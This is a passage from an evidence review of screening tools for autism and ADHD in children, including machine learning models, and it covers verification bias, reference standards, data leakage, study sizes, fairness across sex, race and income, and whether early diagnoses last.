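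Both objections seem strong, and the measurements give some support to the second. The cup, a hollow in the centre of the optic disc, averaged 53% of the disc's height in the controls and 44% in the children with ADHD. A large cup is a common reason for sending a child to an eye clinic, because it can be a sign of glaucoma. *Retinal Thinning in Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a separate study that scanned the eyes of 50 patients and 50 controls, found no significant difference in the optic nerve head. Choi and colleagues split their data by patient, so the ADHD Evidence Project appears to be mistaken in also accusing them of putting one eye of a child in the training data and the other in the test data.

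When Choi and colleagues used retinal photographs to try to distinguish children with ADHD from autistic children, the best AUC was 0.63. One explanation is that the two conditions affect the retina similarly. Another is that the hospital photographed both groups of psychiatric patients in much the same way, so the models could not rely on differences in how the images were taken.

Society for Science's *Edward Kang* (2026) describes a student's autism and ADHD models, trained on a large public set of retinal images. Training more models on existing photographs cannot show whether retinal images can be used to detect autism or ADHD unless the children with and without each diagnosis were photographed under the same conditions.

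### Children who screened negative

Researchers who screen thousands of toddlers can rarely assess all of them, so they usually assess only those who screened positive. They then know how many flagged children are autistic but not how many autistic children the test missed. This problem, called verification bias, makes sensitivity look too high.

The Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (CHAT), the forerunner of M-CHAT, looked promising at first because a high share of the children it flagged were autistic. *Autism screening at 18 months of age* describes a follow-up six years later, which found that CHAT had identified only 38% of the children with an autism diagnosis.

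In a hypothetical example, researchers screen 10,000 toddlers, 200 of whom are autistic. The test flags 80 of the 200, so its true sensitivity is 40%. It also flags 490 other children. The measured sensitivity depends on how many of the 120 missed autistic children the researchers later identify.

| Missed autistic children whom the researchers find | Autistic children they know of | Measured sensitivity |
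|---|---|---|
| 0 of 120 | 80 | 100% |
| 14 of 120 | 94 | 85% |
| 60 of 120 | 140 | 57% |
| 120 of 120 | 200 | 40% |

Measured specificity stays at about 95% throughout because 120 children are too few to change it much among more than 9,000 unflagged ones. The PPV stays at 14% because it depends only on the flagged children.

Published M-CHAT results resemble the two ends of this table. The figures for routine care come from two American cohorts that Kurmashev and Karaieva describe, and Amit and colleagues report the specificities.

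| Study | Toddlers | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CHAT-R/F, main validation | More than 16,000 | 85% | 99% | 48% |
| M-CHAT/F, primary care network | 25,999 | 38.8% | 94.9% | 14.6% |
| M-CHAT, Utah health system | 36,233 | 33.1% | 97.8% | 17.8% |

The accuracy calculations for the two routine-care cohorts included fewer children, 20,375 and 26,364. In a third cohort of 54,463 children, sensitivity was similar, at 31.2% for M-CHAT and 27.6% for its revised version.

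Verification bias probably explains much of the gap in sensitivity. In routine care, researchers could search the records for autism diagnoses among all the children, including those who had screened negative. But the routine-care studies also used earlier versions of the questionnaire and followed children for years, so they counted some whose autism may not have been visible at age two. Children who screen positive tend to be diagnosed earlier, so a short study finds a larger share of them than of the autistic children the test missed.

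The likely cause of the fall in PPV is that Utah's clinicians routinely omitted the follow-up interview, which removes most false positives when staff carry it out. Missing follow-up of children who screened negative cannot explain the fall. Poor follow-up of positives also lowers the PPV, because an autistic child who is flagged but never assessed counts as a false positive. In another primary care study that Kurmashev and Karaieva cite, only 40.2% of screen-positive children received even one of the recommended referrals.

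Studies that fully assess every child do not always find low sensitivity. *Single and Repeat Screening with the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers-Revised* assessed every toddler and reported a sensitivity of at least 75%. All of these toddlers had an older autistic sibling, though, and parents who already have an autistic child may notice signs that other parents miss.

The Duke study of SenseToKnow is open to the same bias because it relied on medical records to classify toddlers who had raised no concern. If ten of the 328 toddlers counted as neurotypical were in fact autistic, and the app flagged them no more often than the rest of that group, it would have found about 45 of 59 autistic toddlers, lowering its sensitivity from 87.8% to 76%.

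### Expert assessments and diagnosis codes

Researchers can use records to follow every child, but a code in a record is a weaker reference standard than an expert's assessment. A perfect test given to the same 10,000 toddlers would flag exactly the 200 who are autistic. Suppose the records contain an autism code for 150 of those children and, by mistake, for 49 of the other 9,800. The test would have flagged only 150 of the 199 children with a code, so the researchers would report a sensitivity of 75% even though the test made no errors.

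Errors in the reference standard can also make a test look more accurate than it is, as when a high score prompts the referral that leads to a diagnosis code, or when a model predicts which families reach a specialist.

Assessment by experts who do not know the test result avoids most of these problems, but it costs more and usually happens once, at an age when some autistic children do not yet meet the criteria. The most defensible reference standard for toddlers therefore combines a blinded assessment at about three with a later check of the records. Among their 16 tools, Arslan and Gül found reference standards ranging from full multidisciplinary assessments to register diagnoses.

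### Cut-offs, leaked data and new settings

A cut-off will look more accurate than it is if it is tested on the same children used to choose it. If a test gives random scores to 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic children, its Youden index should be 0. But if researchers try every cut-off and keep the best, the measured index will average about 0.17, equivalent to a sensitivity and specificity of 58% or 59% each. The effect shrinks in larger samples. The Duke team chose SenseToKnow's cut-off using the same toddlers on whom it reported accuracy, so the published figures are probably slightly too high. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the cut-off on one part of the data and applying it to another.

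Data leakage, which occurs when information about the test children reaches the model during training, is more damaging. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Code Error in "Diagnostic Classification and Prognostic Prediction"*, examined the code for a model that classified people as autistic or not from common genetic variants. The code had put about 80% of the people in the test set in the training set as well, so the model was largely classifying people it had been trained on. The journal's publisher retracted the original paper because of analytical errors (JMIR, *Retraction*, 2025). O'Sullivan could find the mistake because the code was available, which is not true of most commercial tools.

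External validation protects against many of these faults at once, because a shortcut or leak in one hospital's data seldom exists in another's, but it is rare in this field. Among Arslan and Gül's 16 tools, only EarliPoint had an independent replication group, and its specificity was lower there. They also credit the Israeli well-baby model in their table because its cohort covered a whole population, but that large sample came from a single source.

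It is hard to predict how a model will behave in a new setting. *From Canon to Nikon* (2026) tested models trained on images from one make of retinal camera on images from another. For grading diabetic eye disease, one model's agreement with the correct grades fell from 0.637 to 0.503, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while another's, using images of the same resolution, rose from 0.662 to 0.716. A developer whose app runs on one model of tablet would need to repeat the accuracy study, or at least run a smaller comparison, before moving to another.

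Questionnaires also need new validation when they are revised. The M-CHAT-R/F changed in March 2025, and Bacopoulou, Dimitriou and colleagues (2026) tested a Greek version of the update in *Validation of the Updated (March 2025) Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers*.

### A study that followed up the negatives

In *Autism Screening in the First Year and Beyond*, Gangi, Parikh and colleagues (2026) set out to avoid verification bias. Between 2018 and 2024 they recruited 2,005 babies, nearly all in California, without selecting for a raised chance of autism. Parents completed three screening tests online when their child was 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 months old. The tests were M-CHAT-R, the Infant-Toddler Checklist, and VIRSA, in which parents choose the video clip that most resembles their own child.

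The team invited any child who tested positive on any test at any age for a diagnostic assessment by video call at 24 and 36 months. It also assessed a random sample of about 10% of the children who had tested negative every time. The examiners did not know the screening results. All families received three surveys at 36 months, including one about autism diagnoses made elsewhere, and the team contacted them again at the end of the study. An unassessed child counted as non-autistic only if the family had returned at least two surveys and none indicated a concern.

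Of the 1,641 children with a known outcome, 848 had an assessment and 99 were autistic. The table shows the main results for the second year of life.

| Test | Age | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CHAT-R | 18 months | 63% | 90% | 29% |
| M-CHAT-R | 24 months | 53% | 97% | 53% |
| Infant-Toddler Checklist | 24 months | 60% | 96% | 47% |
| Positive on either test | 24 months | 69% | 94% | 44% |
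| Positive on either test at either age | 18 or 24 months | 88% | 83% | 26% |

For M-CHAT-R, these sensitivities lie between the 85% in the validation study and the 33% to 39% in routine care, as might be expected of a careful study. In this sample, 6% of the children were autistic, and the PPVs would be lower in populations with lower prevalence. At 2% prevalence, the 53% PPV for M-CHAT-R at 24 months would fall to 27%. No test worked in the first year. At six months, M-CHAT-R flagged all but seven of 1,515 babies, though its developers had validated it only from 16 months.

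Gangi and colleagues scored M-CHAT-R without its follow-up interview because they wanted to find as many missed children as possible. The interview would have raised specificity but could not have raised sensitivity, as it never adds children to the flagged group.

This design still left about 18% of the children with no known outcome. The surveys also relied on parents, so a parent who missed the signs on the 24-month questionnaire might miss them again at 36 months, and the child would count as a correct negative. Even these sensitivities may therefore be a little high. The design would suit a machine learning tool well, because the model's score could be one more test used to decide which children to invite.

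### Reporting and appraisal standards

Reporting standards are checklists of what a paper should contain. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model based on regression or machine learning. Among other things, authors should explain where the data came from, how they defined the outcome, chose the sample size and handled missing data, and how performance varied between groups. STARD-AI (2025) extends STARD, the checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, with items on the datasets and on how the researchers built and tested the AI system.

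Reviewers use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge how far they can trust a prediction model study, by answering questions about the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. They judge the development of a model separately from its evaluation, so a carefully built model can still receive a poor rating for how its developers tested it.

A study can be fully reported and still be unsound. Kim and colleagues followed the STARD reporting checklist, and their paper gives the dates that reveal the problem with the controls, but nothing in the checklist prevented a comparison between two different sets of photographs. Gaps in a completed checklist can also be informative. The checklist for Choi and colleagues' ADHD study gives no page number for five items, including a simple table of test results against diagnoses and the range of other diagnoses among the controls, which matters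 a great deal because the controls were eye-clinic patients.

Reviewers have not applied the appraisal tools consistently to autism and ADHD models. Arslan and Gül did not score the 16 studies they reviewed, as is normal for a scoping review, but they listed recurring faults and called a formal appraisal a necessary next step. They also noted that industry sponsored the main trials of both FDA-authorised devices, Canvas Dx and EarliPoint. An evidence update on autism screening, cited by Kurmashev and Karaieva, found that many accuracy studies lacked blinding, lost participants or did not fully follow up children who had screened negative.

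### The smallest study that could support a screening claim

A developer who claims that a tool can screen all toddlers needs to test it on toddlers like those it would screen. The study should invite every toddler who attends routine visits at several clinics, at least one of which supplied no training data. The developer should finalize the model and cut-off beforehand and report a result for every child, including those whose recording failed.

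The number of autistic children determines how precisely such a study can measure sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d, the usual approximation is:

Autistic children needed = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) ÷ d²

Estimating an expected sensitivity of 85% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025, or 196 autistic children. At a prevalence of 2%, a study would need about 9,800 toddlers to include that many.

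| Expected sensitivity | Margin | Autistic children needed | Toddlers needed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | ±10 points | 49 | 2,450 |
| 85% | ±5 points | 196 | 9,800 |
| 50% | ±10 points | 97 | 4,850 |
| 50% | ±5 points | 385 | 19,250 |

The Duke study had 49 autistic toddlers, so its 87.8% sensitivity has a margin of error of about nine percentage points before any allowance for bias. About 10,000 toddlers with complete follow-up is a reasonable minimum for a national programme. A study that lost the same proportion of families as Gangi and colleagues did would have to enrol about 12,200. For ADHD at 5% prevalence, the same precision would take about 3,900 children, but researchers would have to follow them well into school and collect reports from both teachers and parents.

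These totals assume that the researchers know which of the unflagged children are autistic. Suppose a tool with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 10,000 toddlers. It flags 660, of whom 170 are autistic, and misses 30 autistic children among the other 9,340. Assessing a random tenth of those 9,340 would take 934 appointments and find about three autistic children. Three cases in that sample would be consistent with about 6 to 88 missed children in total, so even after almost 1,600 assessments, the study could only place the tool's sensitivity between about 66% and 97%.

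A better plan concentrates assessments where missed cases are likely. Researchers could assess every child who screens positive on the new tool or M-CHAT-R/F, or whose parent or clinician is concerned, along with a large share of those who scored just below the cut-off and a small random sample of the rest. They would then weight each child's result by the inverse of that child's chance of being chosen. Searching every child's records at age six or later would find some of the remaining cases. A search at age four would have missed more than half of the autistic children in Duke's records.

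## Accuracy across sex, race, language and income

A study large enough to measure a tool's average sensitivity can still be too small to show how well it works for girls, Black children or children from poorer families. Few developers have checked accuracy for such groups. Among the 16 tools in their review, Arslan and Gül found only one, SenseToKnow, with stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity. The Israeli well-baby model's developers reported results by sex. EarliPoint's developers tested it on a more diverse sample the second time but did not report accuracy for each group. No tool had results by family income or language.

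SenseToKnow's results don't fully support the word "stable". The table gives Perochon and colleagues' figures for how often the app flagged autistic and neurotypical toddlers in each group.

| Group | Autistic, flagged | Sensitivity | Neurotypical, flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 33 of 38 | 86.8% | 35 of 158 | 77.8% |
| Girls | 10 of 11 | 90.9% | 28 of 170 | 83.5% |
| White | 19 of 23 | 82.6% | 44 of 255 | 82.7% |
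| Black | 10 of 11 | 90.9% | 13 of 28 | 53.6% |
| Other races | 14 of 15 | 93.3% | 6 of 45 | 86.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 12 of 13 | 92.3% | 2 of 22 | 90.9% |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 31 of 36 | 86.1% | 61 of 306 | 80.1% |

The app wrongly flagged almost half of the neurotypical Black children, compared with about one in six of the White children. The paper's abstract mentions only that sensitivity was similar, and later reviews have repeated this. *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* (Han, Weng and Xu, 2026) cites the similar sensitivity as a sign that AI screening can perform equitably.

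### How much 28 children can show

The 95% confidence interval for specificity is about 36% to 70% for Black children, based on 28 neurotypical children, and about 78% to 87% for White children. Specificity in the sample was 29 percentage points lower for Black children, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 47 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the true gap could be less than half the measured one.

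The evidence for equal sensitivity is weaker than the evidence for unequal specificity. The study included only 11 autistic Black children, and the app identified 10 of them (91%). If it had missed one more, sensitivity would have been 82%. The data are compatible with a sensitivity in Black children anywhere from 20 points lower to 20 points higher than in White children, so they do not show that the app is equally sensitive in both groups.

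The cause of the low specificity is unknown. Some of the 13 flagged children may have been autistic without a diagnosis, because the team classified most neurotypical children from medical records up to age four. Undiagnosed autism cannot plausibly explain the whole gap, however. For specificity in Black children to match that in White children, about 10 of the 13 would have to be autistic, which would make 21 of the 39 Black children in this comparison autistic.

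The single cut-off might also be too low for Black children, since the app flagged a larger share of them than of White children, both among those with autism and among those without. A higher cut-off would reduce the false alarms. But the app also seemed worse at telling autistic from non-autistic children among Black children (an AUC of 0.81, against 0.87 among White children), so matching the false alarm rate in White children would probably mean missing a larger share of autistic children than it does in White children.

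A third possibility is that the software tracked some children's faces less reliably. The model treats a missing measure as information, so more tracking failures in one group could raise that group's scores. The developers could check this by comparing the amount of missing data between groups.

If the measured figures held in a population where 2% of toddlers were autistic, the app would wrongly flag about 4,550 of every 10,000 Black toddlers and 1,690 of every 10,000 White toddlers. The PPV would be about 4% for Black children and 9% for White children. A health service could not reasonably put the app into general use on these figures, but they are too uncertain to show that its method cannot work for Black children. Larger studies should settle the question, and Perochon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that some were under way.

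The existing questionnaire's accuracy also varies between groups. Engelhard and colleagues note that an earlier version of M-CHAT-R/F performed worse among girls, children from racial and ethnic minorities, and children from lower-income households. A new tool with some variation might still be an improvement, but researchers would have to give both tests to the same children to find out.

### Why a flag means less for a girl

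A tool that is equally accurate in two groups has a lower PPV in the group where the condition is rarer. This matters for every autism tool because autism is diagnosed much more often in boys. The next table applies SenseToKnow's accuracy in each sex to different prevalences.

| Prevalence used | PPV, boys | PPV, girls |
|---|---|---|
| The Duke sample | 48.5% | 26.3% |
| About 2% for both sexes (the paper's adjustment) | 7.7% | 10.5% |
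| England's recorded rates, 2.8% and 0.65% | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| US rates at age eight, 4.9% and 1.4% | 16.9% | 7.4% |

The paper's adjustment uses the same autism rate for boys and girls, so the app's slightly better accuracy in girls makes a flag look more reliable for them than for boys. With England's recorded rates, about 1 in 10 flagged boys would be autistic, compared with only 1 in 29 flagged girls.

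The paper also gives conflicting counts of neurotypical children. Its sample description lists 170 boys and 158 girls, which fits the totals in the abstract, but its accuracy results list 158 boys and 170 girls. If the paper swapped the results for neurotypical boys and girls, the PPVs at England's rates would be about 13% for boys and 2.6% for girls. The gap would be wider, and the app would no longer be more accurate in girls.

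England's recorded rate for girls is probably too low, because services miss some autistic girls. If they missed half, the true rate would be 1.3% and the PPV for girls would be about 7%, still lower than for boys. Sensitivity for girls may also be lower than measured, because the girls whom services miss may have less obvious signs, and a tool tested on 11 diagnosed girls might miss them too.

### Learning from past diagnoses

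A child receives an autism diagnosis only if someone notices the child's autistic traits, makes a referral and carries out an assessment. USC Chan's *Using Machine Learning with Real-World Data to Identify Autism Risk in Children*, a research project description, says delayed and missed diagnoses disproportionately affect girls and Latino children, partly because clinicians are less likely to recognise the signs in them and refer them. Han and colleagues add that some autistic girls hide their traits around other people, and that most training data come from boys.

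A model trained on past diagnoses learns these patterns along with the signs of the condition. This can happen even when the model is not given a child's race or sex, because other entries in the record can stand in for them. *Analysis of more than 82,000 autistic children's healthcare usage data* (McNulty, 2022) describes significant differences in how autistic children of different sexes, races and ethnicities use health care, so their records differ as well. The best-known example of this kind of error comes from outside child health. Han and colleagues describe a widely used US algorithm that used past health care spending to measure illness. It under-identified Black patients with complex needs because spending reflected access to care as well as illness.

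Past diagnoses also distort the check for bias. Suppose two groups both match the earlier invented example of 1,000 toddlers, in which the tool flags 24 of the 30 autistic children and has a PPV of 20%. Services have diagnosed 24 of the 30 autistic children in the first group but only 12 in the second. If researchers use those diagnoses as the reference standard, they will find a PPV of about 16% in the first group and 8% in the second. The tool would appear to work half as well in the second group, and a developer who tried to correct this by flagging fewer of those children would make the original problem worse.

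The three main results by group from health-record models all use recorded diagnoses, so they are open to this distortion.

Engelhard and colleagues found that their autism models ranked girls more accurately than boys, and White children more accurately than Black children. The recorded autism rates were similar by race, at 2.2% of Black and 2.0% of White children, so a shortage of diagnosed Black children does not obviously explain the racial difference in accuracy. The result for girls may overstate how well the models detect autism in girls. If doctors mainly diagnose girls with marked signs or complicated medical histories, the diagnosed girls will be easier for a model to pick out.

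Hill and colleagues found that Duke's newer ADHD model performed similarly across sex, race, ethnicity and insurance status. This is the most encouraging of the three results, and one of the few with any information related to income. However, the study compared the model with doctors' diagnoses, and a model could match those equally well in every group while missing the same inattentive girls that doctors miss. Similar AUCs also do not guarantee similar sensitivity at one cut-off, since scores in one group may be lower overall.

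In a 2025 study, Angell and colleagues tested autism models for fairness using electronic health records from 70,803 autistic and 212,409 other children. They found significant fairness and bias problems, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for pediatric health*. The study's size makes this finding stronger evidence than a gap among 28 children. However, the sample included three non-autistic children for each autistic child, so any PPV calculated from it would be far too high for a general population.

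*Using mixture cure models to address algorithmic bias in diagnostic timing* (Wu, Davis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for groups whose diagnoses come later. If records stop at age six and one group is usually diagnosed at seven, an ordinary model treats many autistic children in that group as non-autistic. A mixture cure model separately estimates whether a child will ever be diagnosed and when. Wu and colleagues evaluated it on simulated data and on North Carolina Medicaid records for children born in 2014 and followed until 2023. The method can allow for late diagnoses but not for autistic children who are never diagnosed.

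In dementia research, *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* treats people without a diagnosis as unknown instead of healthy, and uses estimates of how common the disease is in each racial group to decide how many of them probably have it. Autism researchers would need trustworthy prevalence estimates for each group to use this method, but the available estimates mostly come from the same services that miss children.

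### Other languages and countries

Han and colleagues warn that models that measure behaviour may misread gaze, facial expressions and styles of interaction that vary between cultures. Language could also affect accuracy. SenseToKnow measures how closely a toddler's gaze follows a filmed conversation, which may depend on whether the child knows the language. The app has English and Spanish versions, and the Duke study enrolled only families who spoke one of those languages, so the app's accuracy for other families is unknown.

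One of the few direct tests across countries used Q-CHAT-10, a ten-question checklist for toddlers. In *Evaluating Multicultural Autism Screening for Toddlers Using Machine Learning on the QCHAT-10*, Sollis, Wall and Washington trained one model on 1,054 toddlers from New Zealand and another on 506 from Saudi Arabia. They tested each model on the other country's data and then on 252 Polish toddlers.

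| Trained in | Tested in | Labels in the test data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Saudi Arabia | Questionnaire score | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Saudi Arabia | New Zealand | Questionnaire score | 98% | 98% | 1.00 |
| New Zealand | Poland | Clinical diagnosis | 79% | 91% | 0.94 |
| Saudi Arabia | Poland | Clinical diagnosis | 77% | 92% | 0.93 |
| Poland | Poland | Clinical diagnosis | 87% | 89% | 0.94 |

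The near-perfect results between New Zealand and Saudi Arabia are circular, because the labels there are questionnaire scores. The Polish results are more informative: the foreign models ranked Polish toddlers about as well as a model trained in Poland, which suggests that the answers mean about the same thing in all three countries. But the foreign models missed more autistic children at the same cut-off, so a service adopting one would need to check the cut-off on its own population.

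Using fewer questions weakened the models. With four questions instead of ten plus the child's age, sex and family history, the New Zealand model's AUC in Poland fell to 0.85. Lowering its cut-off to catch more autistic children raised sensitivity to 91% but reduced specificity to 50%. The most useful question also differed by country. It was about using simple gestures in New Zealand, following a parent's gaze in Saudi Arabia, and pointing to ask for something in Poland.

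Sollis and colleagues also describe a method in which untrained raters watched short home videos of children and answered questions about them, and a model scored the answers. Its sensitivity was 94.5% for American children but 76% in a later study of Bangladeshi children.

### Family income

Evidence on income is thinner still, and the clearest example comes from asthma. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes models whose balanced error rate (the average of the error rates for affected and unaffected children) was 35% higher for children in the poorest quarter. One reason was that 41% of the poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of the better-off children. Autism and ADHD models that use medical records could fail in the same way, because children who rarely see a doctor have little in their records. Developers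 could test for this by reporting accuracy by number of visits as well as by income.

### Measures of fairness

*Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (Kaat, Campagna and colleagues, 2026) uses five measures of fairness, and other studies use a sixth, demographic parity.

| Measure | What should be the same in every group |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The share of all children whom the tool classifies correctly |
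| Equalised odds | Both sensitivity and specificity |
| PPV parity | The share of flagged children who have the condition |
| NPV parity | The share of unflagged children who do not have it |
| Treatment equality | The number of false positives per missed child |
| Demographic parity | The share of children whom the tool flags |

Equalised odds and PPV parity conflict when the condition is more common in one group, unless the test produces no false positives. A tool that satisfies equalised odds has the same positive likelihood ratio for boys and girls. If boys are more likely than girls to have the condition before the test, flagged boys are also more likely to have it than flagged girls, so PPV differs between the sexes.

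SenseToKnow's overall accuracy shows how large the conflict can be. If its sensitivity of 87.8% and specificity of 80.8% held for both sexes, its PPV at England's recorded rates would be 11.6% for boys and 2.9% for girls. To give girls the same PPV as boys without missing more autistic girls, specificity for girls would have to rise to 95.6%. A developer who could not achieve that could still equalise PPV by raising the cut-off for girls, which would miss more autistic girls, or by lowering the cut-off for boys until their PPV fell to the girls' level.

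### An algorithm for toddlers already receiving help

Kaat and colleagues tested their measures on an algorithm intended as a diagnostic aid. They studied 639 toddlers in Illinois, 80.4% of them autistic, who were already receiving early intervention, a public service for young children with delays. The algorithm combined a parent interview, an observation by video call, and checklists from parents and the professionals who worked with the child. The reference standard was an expert team's diagnosis, which avoids much of the bias in past records. Sensitivity was 90% and specificity was 84% in the 213 toddlers held back for testing.

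The algorithm failed the equalised odds test for every characteristic Kaat and colleagues examined, mostly because of differences in specificity. False positives were more common among boys, White children, children without cognitive delays and children whose parents had already suspected autism. The team concludes that the algorithm systematically underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups.

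Their data support that conclusion only weakly. Rarer false positives mean that the algorithm seldom flagged non-autistic children in a group, which is good for those children. Underdiagnosis means missing autistic children, and the results there were mixed. The algorithm missed more children with cognitive delays and more children from smaller racial groups than White children, but it also missed more boys than girls. Only 41 of the 213 toddlers were not autistic, so the specificity analysis depends on six or seven false positives. Kaat and colleagues also reverse two definitions. Equalised odds compares children with the same true diagnosis, and PPV parity compares children with the same test result.

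In the study, the two clinical instruments that supplied the algorithm's inputs also failed several fairness measures when the team scored them in the usual way, so uneven results between groups are not unique to machine learning.

### Reweighting ADHD predictions in London

Developers can also change a model's training data to make its predictions more equal. In *Assessing machine learning for fair prediction of ADHD in school pupils*, Ter-Minassian, Viani and colleagues (2022) linked the school records of 56,258 pupils in south London to records from the local mental health service. The models used information including teachers' assessments at ages four to seven, attendance and special educational needs. Their AUC for predicting ADHD was about 0.86, but only about 0.70 among pupils who had been referred to the mental health service.

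The researchers compared pupils who were white and spoke English as a first language with pupils to whom neither applied. They used disparate impact, the chance of a positive prediction in the second group divided by the chance in the first. A value of 1 means the model flags both groups at the same rate, which is called demographic parity. Disparate impact was 0.60 for logistic regression and 0.15 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The random forest flagged the second group about one-seventh as often as the first.

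To correct this, the team weighted each combination of group and diagnosis during training. The weight is the number of pupils expected if diagnosis were unrelated to group, divided by the actual number. If a group is expected to have 60 diagnosed pupils but has 30, each of the 30 counts twice. After reweighting, disparate impact was about 1 for both models. The AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.880 for logistic regression and hardly changed for the forest.

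The method assumes that ADHD is equally common in both groups. Ter-Minassian and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that services underdiagnose ADHD in some ethnic groups. Their data suggest widespread underdiagnosis, since 1.2% of pupils had a diagnosis, compared with 5.3% in surveys worldwide. But the study did not assess any of the pupils whom the reweighted models newly flagged, so nobody knows how many have ADHD. The AUC can't be used to work this out, because it is calculated from the same incomplete diagnoses.

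The assumption is easier to defend for the use that Ter-Minassian and colleagues emphasise, estimating how much ADHD support each area or school needs, because the total only has to be about right. They suggest that predictions for individual children would need greater precision. They did not reweight by sex or deprivation, and they combined all non-white pupils into one category, leaving these gaps for later work.

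### Which measure matters most for screening

Equal sensitivity across groups should be the first priority for a screening tool. Services are known to miss autism and ADHD more often in some groups of children than in others, and a screening programme that did the same would undermine one of the main reasons for screening everyone. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* applies the same reasoning to depression around childbirth. Because women from racial and ethnic minorities were known to be underdiagnosed, the researchers judged bias by the share of cases the models missed. They also trained the models to predict the result of a screening questionnaire, which depends less than a diagnosis does on who reaches a doctor.

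Equal sensitivity is not enough on its own, because a tool could reach it by flagging half the children in a group. SenseToKnow's results for Black children illustrate the problem. A deployment standard should therefore also limit the gap in specificity, which means requiring approximate equalised odds. PPV parity would be a poor requirement for autism screening because it would push developers towards tools that miss more girls. Families still need to know the PPV for a child like theirs, so developers should report it for each group using that group's prevalence. Demographic parity makes sense only where there is good reason to think the true rates are equal.

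The main objection to this ranking is that a biased reference standard also biases estimates of sensitivity. If clinicians miss autism in girls during a full assessment, a tool that misses the same girls will appear equally sensitive in girls and boys. Assessing every child in the sample, rather than only those referred, removes part of this bias. Assessors who know how autism can appear in girls and in different cultures could remove some of the rest.

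### How many children each group needs

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for pediatric health* recommends reporting results by age, sex, ethnicity, language, disability, geography and socioeconomic context where feasible, but does not set a minimum number of children. A reasonable minimum for each group is 50 children with the condition and 250 without it, all with a reliable reference diagnosis. If true sensitivity were about 85% and true specificity about 80%, the margins of error would be about 10 percentage points for sensitivity and 5 for specificity.

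That minimum would reveal only large gaps. With 50 affected children in each group, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity between two groups is about 14 percentage points. With 200 in each group it falls to 7, so 200 would be a better requirement before a national programme. The table shows how many children researchers would have to test to find that many cases.

| Group and condition | Prevalence | Children tested for 50 cases | Children tested for 200 cases |
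|---|---|---|---|
| Boys, autism, England's recorded rate | 2.8% | 1,790 | 7,140 |
| Girls, autism, England's recorded rate | 0.65% | 7,690 | 30,770 |
| Any group, autism | 2% | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Any group, ADHD | 5% | 1,000 | 4,000 |

A study of 10,000 toddlers is large enough to measure overall sensitivity, but at England's recorded rate it would include only about 33 autistic girls. Finding 50 would take about 15,400 toddlers. An unselected study would need 50,000 toddlers to include 2,500 from a minority group that makes up 5% of toddlers.

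Researchers can reduce these totals by recruiting more heavily at clinics that serve smaller groups, or by pooling studies that use the same version of the tool and the same reference standard. Recruiting extra children from one group does not distort sensitivity or specificity within that group, as long as researchers invite every eligible child and not only those who have raised concern. If a group still falls short, the developer should publish the counts and make no claim of equal accuracy. The Duke study had 11 autistic girls and 11 autistic Black children, too few to meet the floor for either group.

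## Whether earlier detection helps the children found

A tool that was equally accurate for every group of children could still fail the UK criteria. Even if a test identified every autistic toddler in a district with no false alarms, the programme would achieve nothing if those toddlers waited as long for help as they would have anyway, or if help at two did no more for them than help at four. The UK committee therefore asks for evidence that children found by screening do better than they would under usual care, in which a parent, nurse or teacher notices something and seeks an assessment.

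The Exeter Test Group, an English research team, reviewed the evidence on autism screening for the UK National Screening Committee and reported in 2023. The group was unsure how well the tests work in the general population, but it saw two other gaps as the main obstacles. Nobody knows how many toddlers keep an autism diagnosis into school age, and there is little evidence that early support helps the children whom screening finds.

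### Whether an early autism diagnosis lasts

The group found five studies in which clinicians diagnosed toddlers found mostly through screening and reassessed them up to two years later.

| Study | Diagnosed as autistic | Kept the diagnosis | Share (95% confidence interval) | Second assessor unaware of the first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2021 | 9 | 9 | 100% (66–100%) | No |
| United States, 2019 | 400 | 336 | 84% (80–87%) | No |
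| Australia, 2017 | 32 | 23 | 71.9% (53–86%) | Yes |
| Sweden, 2016 | 71 | 66 | 93% (84–98%) | Probably not |
| United States, 2013 | 56 | 56 | 100% (94–100%) | No |

Only the Australian team hid the first diagnosis from the clinicians who made the second, and its figure is the lowest. A clinician who knows that a child already has a diagnosis may be slow to remove it, so the other figures are probably too high. The 100% figure in the 2013 American study also covers only the clearer cases, because clinicians could postpone difficult decisions. They did so for 14 toddlers and later ruled out autism in 10 of them.

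The Australian figure of 71.9%, however, is too low by today's criteria. The study used an older classification that separated "autism" from a broader group that included Asperger's disorder, and the figure is the share of the broader group who stayed in it. Of the 30 children who started in the stricter group, 12 stayed and 17 moved to the broader one. DSM-5 has a single category, and at least 52 of the 62 children in the two groups (84%) would have stayed in it. The largest study also found 84%, which suggests that about one in six toddlers diagnosed at around two would lose the diagnosis by four.

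Few of those children turn out to have no difficulties. In the largest study, 64 children lost their diagnosis, but more than half still had some features of autism and others had a delay. Clinicians judged only about seven of the original 400 to be developing typically. In the English study, described in *Quantitative Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (Q-CHAT)*, six children whom clinicians had not judged autistic at age two had gained a diagnosis of possible autism by age four.

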